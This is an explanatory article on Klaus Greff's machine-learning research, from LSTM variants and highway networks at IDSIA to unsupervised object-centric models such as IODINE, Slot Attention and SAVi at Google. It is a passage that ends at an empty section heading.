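# Klaus Greff: research career from IDSIA to Google DeepMind

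## Doctoral work in Lugano: recurrent and very deep networks, 2014 to 2017

Klaus Greff is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind whose work ranges from recurrent networks to networks that divide a scene into objects. Greff took a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Jürgen Schmidhuber, and papers from February 2014 to December 2016 list the address of Schmidhuber's laboratory, IDSIA. In February 2026, Greff's entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, still listed a later affiliation, the Brain Team of Google Research in Switzerland. Greff's page on the site of BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, dates from about 2025 and lists Google DeepMind.

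Greff's first two papers, both from 2012, have little to do with his later work. One, written with André Brandão and three others, compared algorithms for separating foreground from background in images from a consumer depth camera. The other, written with Daniel Engel and five others, was about visual tools for analysing mass-spectrometry data in air-quality research.

IDSIA, the Istituto Dalle Molle di Studi sull'Intelligenza Artificiale, is an AI institute at Manno, near Lugano. The Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), which grants the doctorates, shares it with the Scuola universitaria professionale della Svizzera italiana (SUPSI), a university of applied sciences. Schmidhuber is IDSIA's scientific director and, according to the European Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, also co-chairs a centre for generative AI at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia.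 Greff's main collaborators at IDSIA, apart from Schmidhuber, were Rupesh Kumar Srivastava, another of Schmidhuber's doctoral students, and Jan Koutník.

The problem they shared was depth. A neural network consists of connected units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed non-linear function. A layer's outputs are a representation of the network's input. In training, backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and the weights then move a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Srivastava (2018) explains in *New Architectures for Very Deep Learning* that training gets harder as layers are added, because the outputs become less sensitive to the weights near the input. The gradient that reaches an early layer is a product with one factor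 for every layer above it, so it can become tiny in a deep network, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If each factor is 0.5, a hundred layers shrink the gradient to less than one part in 10^30.

### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have the same problem with long sequences. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its previous state back in at each step, so a hundred steps behave like a hundred layers. The established solution was long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, forgets and outputs.

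*A Clockwork RNN* (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, 2014) proposed a simpler design, which splits the recurrent layer into modules with clock periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A module recomputes its values only when its period divides the number of the current time step, and otherwise keeps its previous values. At step 6, for example, only the modules with periods 1 and 2 update. Connections between modules run only from slower to faster ones, so the slow modules can retain long-range information without interference from the fast ones, which use it as context. The network also needs fewer weights and less computation than an ordinary recurrent network with the same number of units.

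Koutník and colleagues compared the clockwork network with ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs of equal parameter count, starting each configuration 100 times from different random weights. In the first task, the network had to reproduce a snippet of music, 320 data points long, without any input. The largest clockwork network reached a normalised squared error of 0.007, against 0.04 for the LSTM and 0.46 for the ordinary network. In the second task, the network had to classify 25 spoken words, chosen in groups with a common ending ("making", "walking", "cooking") so that it had to remember how a word began. The error rate was 16.8% for the clockwork network, 34.2% for the LSTM and 66.8% for the ordinary network. These margins are large, but both problems were very small. The word test had 50 recordings, and they called the experiments preliminary.

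The next study was anything but small. By 2015 LSTM had accumulated a good many parts, and nobody had checked systematically which of them it needed. At each step an LSTM cell computes a new content c from its old content and a candidate input z:

c(new) = f · c(old) + i · z

Here f is the forget gate and i the input gate, both between 0 and 1. An output activation function then squashes the content into a fixed range, and an output gate controls how much of it leaves the cell. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) made eight variants of the standard design, each with a single change. Five lacked a gate or an activation function, and one lacked the "peephole" connections through which the gates receive the cell's content. Another tied the forget gate to the input gate, so that f = 1 − i. In the last, every gate received the previous values of all the gates.

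The three tasks were labelling each frame of speech as one of 61 sounds, transcribing handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next step in Bach chorales. The group ran 200 trials with randomly drawn settings for each pairing of a design with a task. The 5,400 trials took the equivalent of about 15 years on a single processor. The group drew its main conclusions from the best tenth of the trials in each pairing.

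No variant significantly beat the standard design. Removing the forget gate or the output activation function significantly worsened results on all three tasks. Removing the input gate, the output gate or the input activation function worsened results on speech and handwriting but made no significant difference on music. Removing the peepholes or tying the input and forget gates together made no significant difference on any task, and both changes reduce the computation the network needs. The learning rate, meaning the size of the training steps, explained more than two thirds of the variation in test results, while momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent, explained less than 1%. Greff and colleagues conceded that the range of learning rates they had searched stopped too low for two of the three tasks. They were not trying to set records, and their best chorale score was well short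 of the best published one.

### Highway Networks

Tie the two gates of an LSTM cell together, replace time steps with layers, and the result is essentially the design that Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, put forward in May of that year. An ordinary layer turns its input x into y = H(x), and nothing of x survives except what H makes of it. The three added a transform gate T, which sets how much of the new value to use, and a carry gate C, which sets how much of the old value to keep:

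y = T(x) · H(x) + C(x) · x

They then set C = 1 − T, which leaves one gate to learn:

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

The formula applies to each unit separately. Suppose a unit receives x = 2, the layer computes H = 5, and the gate is T = 0.1. The output is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, a tenth of the way from the old value to the new one.

The carried term keeps the gradient from shrinking so quickly. If T is 0, the layer copies its input and the gradient passes back unchanged. If T is 1, the layer is an ordinary one. With the gate fixed at 0.1 and the slope of 0.5 used above for H, each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.95. After a hundred layers, about 0.6% of the gradient is left, which is small but usable. Borrowing another idea from LSTM, the group gave the gates a negative bias at the start of training so that every layer would at first mostly copy its input.

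In July, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) gave a fuller account in *Training Very Deep Networks*. They trained plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave both kinds about 5,000 parameters per layer and ran 100 random searches for good settings. The plain networks did well at 10 and 20 layers but markedly worse at 50 and 100. The highway networks did about as well at 50 and 100 layers as at 10 and 20, and at 100 layers their training error was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

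The two papers give less evidence for their deepest networks. The 900-layer network in the May report was still training at publication, and the July paper says only that training "did not stall" in pilot runs beyond 1,000 layers. Neither gives an accuracy for networks this deep. The scores on unseen images come from much shallower networks. A 19-layer highway network correctly classified 92.46% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 set, compared with 91.61% for an earlier method that used the same depth but needed a separate teacher network. On the harder CIFAR-100 set, the group reached 67.76%, compared with 66.29% for the best earlier result they listed.

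Srivastava and colleagues also examined what the gates did in trained networks. In the CIFAR-100 network, most gates were active on average across the data set, but only a few opened for any single image, and different images opened different ones. So the gates did part of the computation as well as making the network easier to train.

### The residual network and the question of credit

In December 2015 four researchers at Microsoft published a design with no gates at all. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, wrote each block of layers as

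y = F(x) + x

so that the block learns only the difference, or residual, between its output and its input. They started from an oddity. A plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one even on its training images, although the extra layers could in principle just copy. With the added x, the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 28.54% to 25.03%. They went on to 152 layers, and an ensemble of such networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an error of 3.57%, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the top five guesses.

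Kaiming He and colleagues cited both highway papers and described the work as "concurrent" with their own on residual networks. They distinguished the two by the gates. A highway gate has parameters and depends on the data, and the layer stops being residual when the gate shuts off the carried input, whereas their shortcut has no parameters and never closes. They added that highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy at depths above 100 layers, which was true of the published results.

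In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) trace the copied input back to the LSTM of 1997 and call the residual network a simplification of the highway network, a special case in which both gates are fixed at 1. Schmidhuber set out a timeline of the idea in September 2025 in an IDSIA technical report, *Who invented deep residual learning?*, which notes that the most cited scientific article of the century so far is a paper on residual learning. *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), a survey by researchers outside the group, accepts the formal relation but observes that learned gates would be unlikely to all end up open by themselves, and that the residual network had a different motivation.

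The algebra partly supports Schmidhuber's side. The 2015 experiments used the form C = 1 − T, in which the two gates cannot both equal 1, so the residual network is a special case only of the more general two-gate formula. The tied form can still be rewritten as x plus a residual, with F = T · (H − x). In the example above, that is 2 + 0.1 × 3, again 2.3. The highway report came out seven months before the residual paper, but that doesn't settle whether removing the gates was a minor simplification or the step that mattered. The two groups ran experiments on that question.

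He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, argued that multiplying the shortcut signal is risky in very deep networks because the factors compound. Their 110-layer network has 54 blocks, and a factor of 0.5 in each would leave less than 10^-16 of the direct signal. On CIFAR-10, the network had an error of 6.61% without gates and at best 8.70% with highway-style gates. With gates, it also failed to train properly for several starting values of the gate bias.

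Greff and colleagues replied that the Microsoft group had severely weakened the gates by computing each from a single pixel position, whereas the original design computed each gate from as much of the image as H. They trained a 50-layer highway network with full gates and a residual network with a matching number of parameters on ImageNet, without tuning the bias. The highway network had a top-five error of 7.53%, compared with 7.17% for the residual network, and a slight variant of the highway network got 7.29%. In a language model, highway layers did much better than residual ones. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 79.13 with tied gates and 91.32 with residual layers, which was hardly better than the 92.60 of a plain layer.

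This refutes the claim that gated networks are inherently hard to train, but it does not answer the compounding argument, which concerned a network twice as deep. The gates do not seem to have helped image recognition enough to justify using them, while the language result suggests that they help when a network must replace some features completely and keep others.

### One estimate, refined in steps

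The same paper, which appeared at a conference in 2017, also offers an explanation of why both designs work. Other researchers had found that deleting almost any one layer of a trained residual network does little damage, and that even shuffling some of its layers raises the error only gradually. Highway networks tolerate deletion in much the same way. In a conventional 15-layer network, however, deleting a layer raises the error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, which is chance for ten classes. If each layer built a new and more abstract representation from the one below, as is usually thought, deleting a layer should ruin residual and highway networks too.

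Greff and colleagues proposed that the blocks within a stage (a run of blocks of the same dimensions) all estimate the same features, with the first block producing a rough estimate and the later ones refining it. In this view, a new level of abstraction begins only where the dimensions change. Deleting a block then removes one round of refinement, and the next block still receives the kind of input it was trained to process.

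Both formulas follow from a single condition. Let A be the value towards which a feature is converging, and require that every block's estimate of A be right on average over the data. Two successive estimates must then have the same average, so whatever a block adds to the previous estimate must average zero. That is the residual network, with a zero-mean F. For the highway network, suppose instead that each block makes a fresh estimate H and mixes it with the old one. The weights must sum to 1 to keep the average right, which is the rule C = 1 − T. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the mixture with the least variance gives H the weight

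T = old variance / (old variance + new variance)

A gate at 0.1 therefore treats the new estimate as nine times as noisy as the old one. Because the gate's bias starts out negative, every layer initially treats its new estimate as the noisier of the two.

They checked the condition on a trained 50-layer residual network with 5,000 images. In the first three of its four stages, the average error of the estimates was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the estimates were too low. The near-zero average alone is weak support, because batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step inside these blocks, pushes the average residual towards zero anyway. A rival account treats a residual network as an ensemble of many shallow ones. Greff objects that this does not explain how a layer can cope when the layers beneath it vary, whereas the refinement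 view does.

### Sacred

Each of the 5,400 trials in the LSTM study had its own learning rate, layer size, momentum and input noise, and a result is of little use without a record of the settings that produced it. Greff wrote Sacred, a software tool for recording experiments so that they can be repeated, and presented it with Schmidhuber at a workshop in 2015. Greff's own list, *Publications*, includes a second paper on Sacred from the 2017 Python in Science conference, with Aaron Klein, Martin Chovanec, Frank Hutter and Schmidhuber. It also includes the first papers on grouping objects and a 2016 paper with Koutník and others on computing with networks of nanoparticles.

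## Learning to separate objects without labels, and the binding problem, 2015 to 2022

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) explains the binding problem, which is the difficulty a network has in keeping the features of one object together and separate from those of another. The paper gives the example of a network with one unit for each of the features "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". A red apple next to a green pear switches on all four units, and a green apple next to a red pear would produce the same pattern.

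A network could avoid the confusion by having a separate unit for every combination, but ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions would then need 1,000 units instead of 30. A unit for "red apple" also would not help the network represent a red object of unfamiliar shape. From 2015 Greff worked on a different solution, which was to divide the input into objects and give each object its own representation. Psychologists call this division perceptual grouping.

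Most systems that find objects in images learn from examples in which people have outlined or named the objects. But people can pick out an object of a kind they have never seen before, so Greff wanted a definition that did not depend on labels. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) defines an object as a group of pixels that help to predict one another but carry no information about pixels outside the group. If one corner of a square is missing, for example, it can be filled in from the rest of the square, and a triangle elsewhere in the image doesn't help.

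The definition suited the test images particularly well because a program had placed the shapes at random, so one shape could not be used to predict another. In photographs, how well one object predicts another is a matter of degree. Cars, for example, tend to be on roads.

### Reconstruction Clustering and Tagger

Reconstruction Clustering, the method in the 2015 paper, measures predictability with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted images. Several copies of the same autoencoder serve as slots, identical containers meant to hold one object each. The method first divides the pixels among the slots at random. Each slot then encodes its share of the image and reconstructs what it can from that share. Next, the method reassigns each pixel according to how well the slots predicted it, and the two steps repeat.

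If the slots are equally likely beforehand, the share of a pixel that goes to slot k is

share(k) = P(k) / (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(K))

where P(k) is the probability that slot k gave to the pixel's actual value. Suppose there are two slots and the pixel is white. One slot gave white a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.2. The first slot gets 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82 of the pixel and the second gets 0.18. In the next round the first slot sees more of the object to which the pixel belongs, so it usually predicts the neighbouring pixels better too. A small initial advantage can grow in this way until the slot holds the whole object.

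Greff and colleagues tested the method on six sets of artificial black-and-white images, including overlapping squares and triangles, crossed bars and groups of handwritten digits. They scored it by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 when a grouping agrees with the true one no better than chance and 1 when the two match. They excluded from the score the background and any pixels where objects overlapped. The method scored above 0.5 on all six sets and above 0.8 on four. Its groupings usually settled within five to ten rounds, although the researchers could not prove that this would always happen.

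However, the autoencoder had trained on images of single objects, which is a mild form of supervision because someone has to supply the objects one at a time. When it trained on crowded images, the slots tended to share every pixel equally. The group had to force each pixel into a single slot to get any separation, and the scores fell.

Greff removed this restriction in work with the Curious AI Company in Helsinki. Reconstruction Clustering assigns pixels by a fixed formula, but the network in *Tagger* (Greff, Rasmus and colleagues, 2016) learns how to assign them. Each slot keeps a reconstruction of the image and a mask, which gives the probability that each pixel belongs to that slot. In every round, the network receives both, along with the remaining error and a measure of how well the slot explains each pixel compared with the other slots, and produces a better reconstruction and mask.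 The network is trained only to restore corrupted images, which can contain several objects from the start of training.

On images of three overlapping shapes, Tagger reached an AMI of 0.79, or 0.97 with a different method of normalising the network's activity. The paper reports 0.61 for Reconstruction Clustering on the same kind of image. The size of Tagger's advantage on this test is uncertain because that figure is hard to reconcile with Greff's later thesis, which reports 0.93 for an autoencoder trained on single shapes and 0.78 for one trained on crowded images.

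A harder test gives better evidence that grouping is useful. Each image contained two heavily overlapping digits filled with different striped textures, on a background with a third texture, and the network had to name both digits. With 1,000 labelled images and 49,000 unlabelled ones, Tagger had an error rate of 24.9%. The Ladder network, which Tagger is built on but which has no grouping, had an error rate of 68.5%. A conventional image network trained on only the labelled images had 79.1%, about the level of chance. With 50,000 labels, the error rate was 7.9% for Tagger and 12.6% for the conventional network. In an informal trial with five people, the best performers got about 30% wrong, and one person needed more than 30 seconds for each image.

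### Neural Expectation Maximization

*Neural Expectation Maximization* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2017) gave the earlier idea a firmer mathematical basis. Greff and Sjoerd van Steenkiste, a colleague at IDSIA, contributed equally to the method. Expectation maximization is a standard statistical procedure for data that come from several hidden sources. It alternates between estimating which source produced each data point and improving the description of each source. Here the data points are pixels and the sources are objects.

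The assignment step is the same as in the worked example above. The improvement step has no exact solution when a neural network turns a slot's representation into an image, so the method takes a small gradient step instead, weighting each pixel by the slot's share of it. Because every operation in the loop is differentiable, backpropagation can run through all the rounds and train the network to produce good groupings. The training loss rewards a slot for predicting its own pixels and penalises it for carrying information about the others. Without the penalty, the loss would not constrain what a slot predicts outside its own object.

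The group also tried a looser version, in which a recurrent network replaces the gradient step. It is no longer guaranteed to converge, but it worked much better. On images of three shapes, the strict version had an AMI of 0.475 and the recurrent version 0.826. Tagger's best score was still higher, but it used about twenty times as many parameters.

The main advance was the move to video, where pixels that belong to one object move together. This is a strong cue to what the object is, and the recurrent version could learn from it by predicting the next frame. The AMI was 0.970 for three shapes moving and bouncing off the walls, and 0.878 for five shapes, which often covered one another. Separating the objects also improved the prediction. A network with five slots made smaller errors than the same network with one, especially when there were many objects.

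The number of slots has to be chosen in advance, and choosing too many worked better than choosing too few. The method scored 0.997 with five slots for three shapes, leaving the spare slots empty, but 0.614 with three slots for five shapes. On moving handwritten digits it scored 0.819, or 0.917 when training began with a small set of digits and added more in stages. A network trained in stages on two digits could also separate three, scoring 0.838. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (van Steenkiste, Chang and colleagues, including Greff, 2018) extended the method to interactions between objects.

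### IODINE

Neither version of Neural Expectation Maximization coped well with colour images. Greff took up that problem during a research internship at DeepMind in London, and the result was IODINE, short for Iterative Object Decomposition Inference Network. Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, describe an image x by K slots, each with a list of numbers z(k). A decoder turns each list into a picture of the object, μ(k), and a mask, m(k). The probability of the whole image is then

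p(x | z) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ m(i,k) · N(x(i); μ(i,k), σ²)

The sum runs over the slots and the product over the pixels. N is a bell curve that peaks when slot k predicts pixel i's actual colour, and σ² sets its width. The masks at each pixel add up to 1, so increasing one slot's mask reduces the total left for the others. All the slots share one decoder, and swapping two slots' contents leaves the image unchanged.

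Finding the right z for a given image is the difficult part. Any slot could explain any pixel, and once one has done so the others need not, so no slot can be settled without regard to the rest. IODINE therefore starts from a rough guess and refines it. For each slot it keeps the mean and spread of a distribution over possible contents, written λ(k), and in each round it draws a sample z(k) from that distribution and applies

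λ(k, new) = λ(k) + f(z(k), x, a(k))

Every slot uses the same refinement network f. Its extra inputs a(k) include the gradient of the loss, which indicates what the other slots have not yet accounted for. Most of the improvement comes in the first three to five rounds of refinement.

The main test used scenes with at most six objects from CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered images of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. IODINE scored 0.988 on the adjusted Rand index, a different measure from AMI that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. It scored 0.992 on images of Tetris pieces and 0.767 on overlapping flat coloured shapes, where it had trouble drawing sharp boundaries. MONet, another DeepMind system by largely the same authors, scored 0.962 on CLEVR and 0.904 on the flat shapes, so IODINE was not clearly better at segmentation.

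Greff and colleagues considered what the slots contained equally important. A simple linear readout could recover an object's colour, shape, size and position from its slot. A model trained on scenes of three to six objects could handle nine when given more slots, with little loss in score. Another model saw green objects and spheres in training, but no green spheres, and could still represent one. This is systematic generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts, but the evidence is an example image, not a score.

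Part of IODINE's success came from its decoder, which has a smooth representation of position built in. With a more conventional decoder, which the group had not tuned much, the CLEVR score dropped to 0.67. IODINE failed on harder images. On photographs from ImageNet, it grouped regions of similar colour, not objects. On textured digits like the ones Tagger had handled three years earlier, it modelled the background and mostly missed the digits. Colour was evidently a strong cue but not a necessary one, since the model still separated the objects in a grey version of CLEVR.

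### The 2020 paper on the binding problem

By 2020 Greff had moved to Google. In a long survey, he, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber applied the same idea much more broadly, attributing several failures of neural networks mainly to the binding problem. The networks needed a great deal of data and coped badly with unfamiliar conditions. Image classifiers relied on texture more than shape, and programs that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when someone moved the paddle slightly. The three argued that the weights of an ordinary network largely fix the routes that information takes, so the network cannot recombine features when a new situation requires it.

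"On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks" (2020) divides the problem into three parts. One is segregation, which means forming objects from raw input. The right division depends on the task. A stack of chairs is best treated as one object by someone moving it, but as several by someone counting the chairs. The paper's main argument for learning segregation without labels is that no set of labels could cover every useful division.

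Representation is the problem of holding several objects at once without mixing up their features. The objects also need a common format so that the network can compare them and apply what it has learned about one to another. Slots are the simplest solution. If each slot belongs to a category, the network cannot hold two objects of the same category. If each slot belongs to a place in the image, an object that moves has to change slots, and the network may lose track of its identity. Identical slots avoid both problems, but they compete for pixels, which IODINE had to resolve by repeated refinement. The survey also covers alternatives to slots, such as marking the features of one object by having their units fire in synchrony, which is one hypothesis about how the brain does it.

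Composition means using objects and relations to build a model of a situation. If a scale shows that a circle is heavier than a square and a star is heavier than the circle, a person can infer that the star is heavier than the square without seeing the two together. To do this, a network has to store "heavier than" separately from the objects and apply it to any pair.

Older AI programs did this kind of reasoning easily, using symbols that programmers had written by hand. Many researchers therefore favoured hybrid systems, in which a neural network recognises the objects and a symbolic program reasons about them. Greff and colleagues preferred networks that learn to behave as if they had symbols, and gave three reasons. First, learning requires less engineering for each task and can work where no expert knowledge exists. Second, perception and reasoning can adapt to each other during training,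 whereas a hybrid has a rigid interface between them. Third, the brain reasons without explicit symbols. The third reason shows that such a system is possible, but not that it is easier to build than a hybrid. The second is stronger, given their view that the right division into objects depends on the task.

### The thesis

Greff's doctoral thesis, *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Object Perception in Neural Networks* (Greff, 2022), combines the four methods with a version of the survey. The Università della Svizzera italiana accepted it on 29 August 2022, more than eight years after Greff's first papers from IDSIA. The LSTM study and the highway networks appear only in the background chapter. The committee page lists Cesare Alippi and Rolf Krause of the university, Mike Mozer of the University of Colorado and Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute in Frankfurt. The acknowledgements thank Michael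 Bronstein in place of Alippi. The survey draws on Singer's research on synchronised firing in the brain. Greff says the chapter on the binding problem came from a close collaboration to which van Steenkiste also contributed substantially.

In the conclusion of his thesis, Greff called segregation "the most neglected and most important" of the three parts of the binding problem. He wrote that perceptual grouping was "far from solved" and that the main challenge was to move from simplified synthetic data to the real world. He expected video to be instrumental in this. Memory was a practical obstacle because training has to store the activity of every slot in every round. On a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, IODINE could process at most four 16-frame sequences at once.

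### Later evidence from models without slots

In the survey, Greff and colleagues also thought that object representations were unlikely to emerge from larger networks and more data alone. They conceded that the large language models of 2020 were evidence that scale might be enough for human-level generalization, but remained pessimistic about learning from raw perceptual data such as images.

For vision, the prediction now looks too pessimistic. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) examined networks that divide an image into small patches and have no object slots. They trained a simple classifier to judge, from the network's representations of two patches, whether both belonged to the same object, and it was right more than 90% of the time. Such a classifier can pick up information that the network never uses,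 so they also removed the signal from the network's activity, and the network performed worse.

This result counts against the prediction more than against the theory behind it. A vision transformer uses attention, which determines, for each new image, which patches each patch takes information from. The 2020 survey had listed attention among the mechanisms that could provide flexible binding, but it underestimated how much such a general mechanism could learn about objects without being designed to do so.

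Knowing which patches belong together solves only part of the binding problem. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem*, found that models which could describe complicated photographs still failed at counting objects and at simple visual analogies. The errors resembled those people make when they judge a scene too quickly to attend to each object in turn. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, looked inside such models and found that they had learned to track objects by position, using an internal index that did not depend on what the object was. When a model attached a feature to the wrong object, the researchers could trace the mistake to a failure of this index.

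Symbol-like binding had therefore emerged through learning, as Greff and colleagues hoped it could. But it was unreliable, and the models had not been designed around objects. These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

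## Google Brain and Google DeepMind: objects in video and 3D scenes, 2020 to 2024

Greff joined Google before finishing the doctorate. The survey on the binding problem, from December 2020, lists Greff at the Brain Team of Google Research in Berlin, twenty months before the university in Lugano accepted the thesis. At the time, Google had a second large AI laboratory, DeepMind in London, where Greff had been an intern. Google merged the Brain Team and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Greff's listed affiliation is Google Research in a paper from March 2023 and Google DeepMind in one from May.

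Greff's main collaborators in these years were Thomas Kipf and Mehdi Sajjadi, both at Google. Of the 16 papers that dblp lists for Greff from 2021 to 2024, 14 have Kipf, Sajjadi or both as co-authors. Much of this work relied on Slot Attention, a method Greff did not invent.

### Slot Attention

IODINE separated objects well but slowly, because it had to redraw the whole image in every round of refinement and compare it with the original. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) found a procedure that needed much less computation. Francesco Locatello did the work as an intern at Google, and Kipf was one of the two senior authors. Greff was not an author, but the team thanked him and five other people in the acknowledgements for "helpful discussions". dblp lists no joint paper by Greff and Locatello. The technical link to Greff's work is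 closer, since the system uses the same decoder and reconstruction loss as IODINE.

An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing one small region. The slots start as random draws from a single shared distribution, so none of them is reserved for a particular kind of object. The method then computes a score M(i,j) for how well feature i matches slot j, and turns the scores into shares:

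share(i,j) = exp(M(i,j)) / Σₗ exp(M(i,l))

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each feature add up to 1, and one slot can get a larger share only if the others get less. Suppose there are two slots, and a feature matches the first with a score of 2 and the second with a score of 0. The first slot gets 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 of the feature and the second gets 0.12. In ordinary attention, each slot's shares would add up to 1 over the features instead, so both slots could concentrate on the same object. Reconstruction Clustering had divided pixels among slots by a similar rule.

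Each slot then averages all the features, weighted by its shares. A small recurrent network, the same one for every slot, combines this average with the slot's previous contents. The updated slots match some features better, and the cycle repeats, normally three times. The decoder draws the image after the last cycle.

Slot Attention matched IODINE on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, and on overlapping flat shapes it had an adjusted Rand index of 0.913, compared with 0.767 for IODINE. Training on the CLEVR scenes took about 24 hours on eight graphics cards, while IODINE took about seven days, and a single card could process 64 images at once instead of four. The method was less reliable on the Tetris pieces, where one of five training runs cut the image into stripes. Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the reported score of 0.995. They expected complicated textures and backgrounds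 to cause the same trouble as in IODINE.

### Video: SAVi and SAVi++

Slot Attention has no memory from one video frame to the next, so an object can end up in a different slot each time. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021), with Greff as last author, introduced SAVi (Slot Attention for Video), which adds this memory. For each frame, a predictor estimates how the slots will change, and lets them exchange information because objects can collide. Slot Attention then corrects the estimate with features from the new frame. On videos of simple 3D shapes, SAVi scored 0.928 without any labels, while Slot Attention applied frame by frame scored 0.073.

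Harder tests required realistic video with a known right answer for every pixel, which is expensive to label by hand. Greff led the development of Kubric, a program that generates such video. The paper describing it, *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022), had 34 authors from Google, DeepMind and universities including Toronto, MIT and Cambridge. Kubric simulates how solid objects fall and collide, and renders the result with Blender, a 3D graphics package. Because the program builds the scene, it can supply each object's outline, motion and distance from the camera. MOVi++, the more realistic of the two datasets in the SAVi study, used 1,028 scanned household objects and about 380 photographic backgrounds. Greff has also worked on Kauldron, an open-source library for training neural networks.

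The earlier approach failed on MOVi++. Slots covered fixed patches or stripes of the image instead of objects, and SIMONe, a rival model that had scored 0.918 on the simple videos, scored only about 0.33. Kipf and colleagues made two changes. They trained SAVi to predict optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, instead of the pixels' colours. Motion remains a useful cue even when textures are complicated. They also gave SAVi a hint about each object in the first frame, either a box around it or a point at its centre.

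With these changes SAVi scored 0.774 with boxes as hints and 0.783 with points. Without optical flow it found no meaningful objects on MOVi++, and without hints its scores fell sharply. Neither the flow nor the hints had to be exact. Flow that another network had estimated from the video worked about as well as the true flow, and the points could be off by about a fifth of an object's size.

The hints are a mild form of supervision, so SAVi only partly met the aim of learning objects without labels, but they give the user some control over what counts as an object. In one example, the data set treated a pair of green toy fists as a single object. SAVi followed the pair when it received one box and each fist separately when it received two. The 2020 survey had argued that the right division into objects depends on the task, and the hints were a practical way to specify that division, although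 the evidence consists of a few examples.

SAVi's reliance on optical flow was another weakness, because flow gives little information about objects that stand still, and a moving camera makes everything appear to move. In *SAVi++*, Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues (2022) therefore trained the model to predict depth, the distance from the camera to each point. They also used a larger image encoder and randomly cropped the training videos. Greff advised the project throughout, helped set its scope and worked on the baselines.

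The benefit was largest on two Kubric data sets in which most objects are at rest, one of them filmed with a moving camera. SAVi scored 0.596 and 0.553 on these, no better overall than repeating the first frame's boxes, which scored 0.680 and 0.547. SAVi++ scored 0.860 and 0.841.

The same group then applied SAVi++ to real driving videos from Waymo, the self-driving car company, using sparse depth measurements from the cars' laser scanners. Its average error in locating objects was 4.4% of the largest possible distance in the frame, while models that predicted colour or depth without the other improvements had errors above 20%. SAVi++ was a real advance on its predecessor, but it did only slightly better than repeating the boxes from the first frame, which gave an error of 5.0%. A model trained with full supervision had an error of 1.1%. The test clips lasted only about two seconds, which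 probably helps to explain why repeating the boxes did so well. The main results depended on correct boxes in the first frame.

### Objects in three dimensions

A network can learn about the layout of a scene from depth measurements, or by seeing the scene from some positions and predicting the view from others. *Object Scene Representation Transformer* (Sajjadi, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) combined view prediction with Slot Attention. Sajjadi and Kipf led the project, and Greff gave general advice and worked on metrics and visualisation.

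The model, OSRT, encodes one or more images of a scene as a set of features, which Slot Attention groups into slots. To draw a new view, it follows a ray from the new camera position through each pixel. It averages the slots, weighted by their relevance to the ray, and decodes only the average. Earlier decoders computed a colour for every slot at every pixel, then discarded most of the results. OSRT could draw 32.5 frames per second, compared with 0.01 for ObSuRF, an earlier 3D model.

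OSRT and ObSuRF separated objects about equally well on easy scenes. On scenes with at least 16 objects and realistic backgrounds, OSRT scored 0.619 from one image and 0.812 from five, while ObSuRF, which could use only one image, scored 0.280. All the scenes were synthetic.

The most informative experiment removed the new views, so OSRT only had to reproduce the images it had received. Its pictures became more accurate, but its object score fell from 0.812 to 0.198. A network can evidently reconstruct images well without finding the objects in them. This is a problem for Greff's reliance on reconstruction since 2015, and it suggests that the training task matters as much as the slots.

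Greff worked on related problems with the same colleagues. The papers listed in dblp include *RUST*, on learning 3D scenes from images without known camera positions; *SlotFormer*, on predicting how objects will move; and *AudioSlots*, on using slots to separate sounds.

### Object slots in PaLM-E

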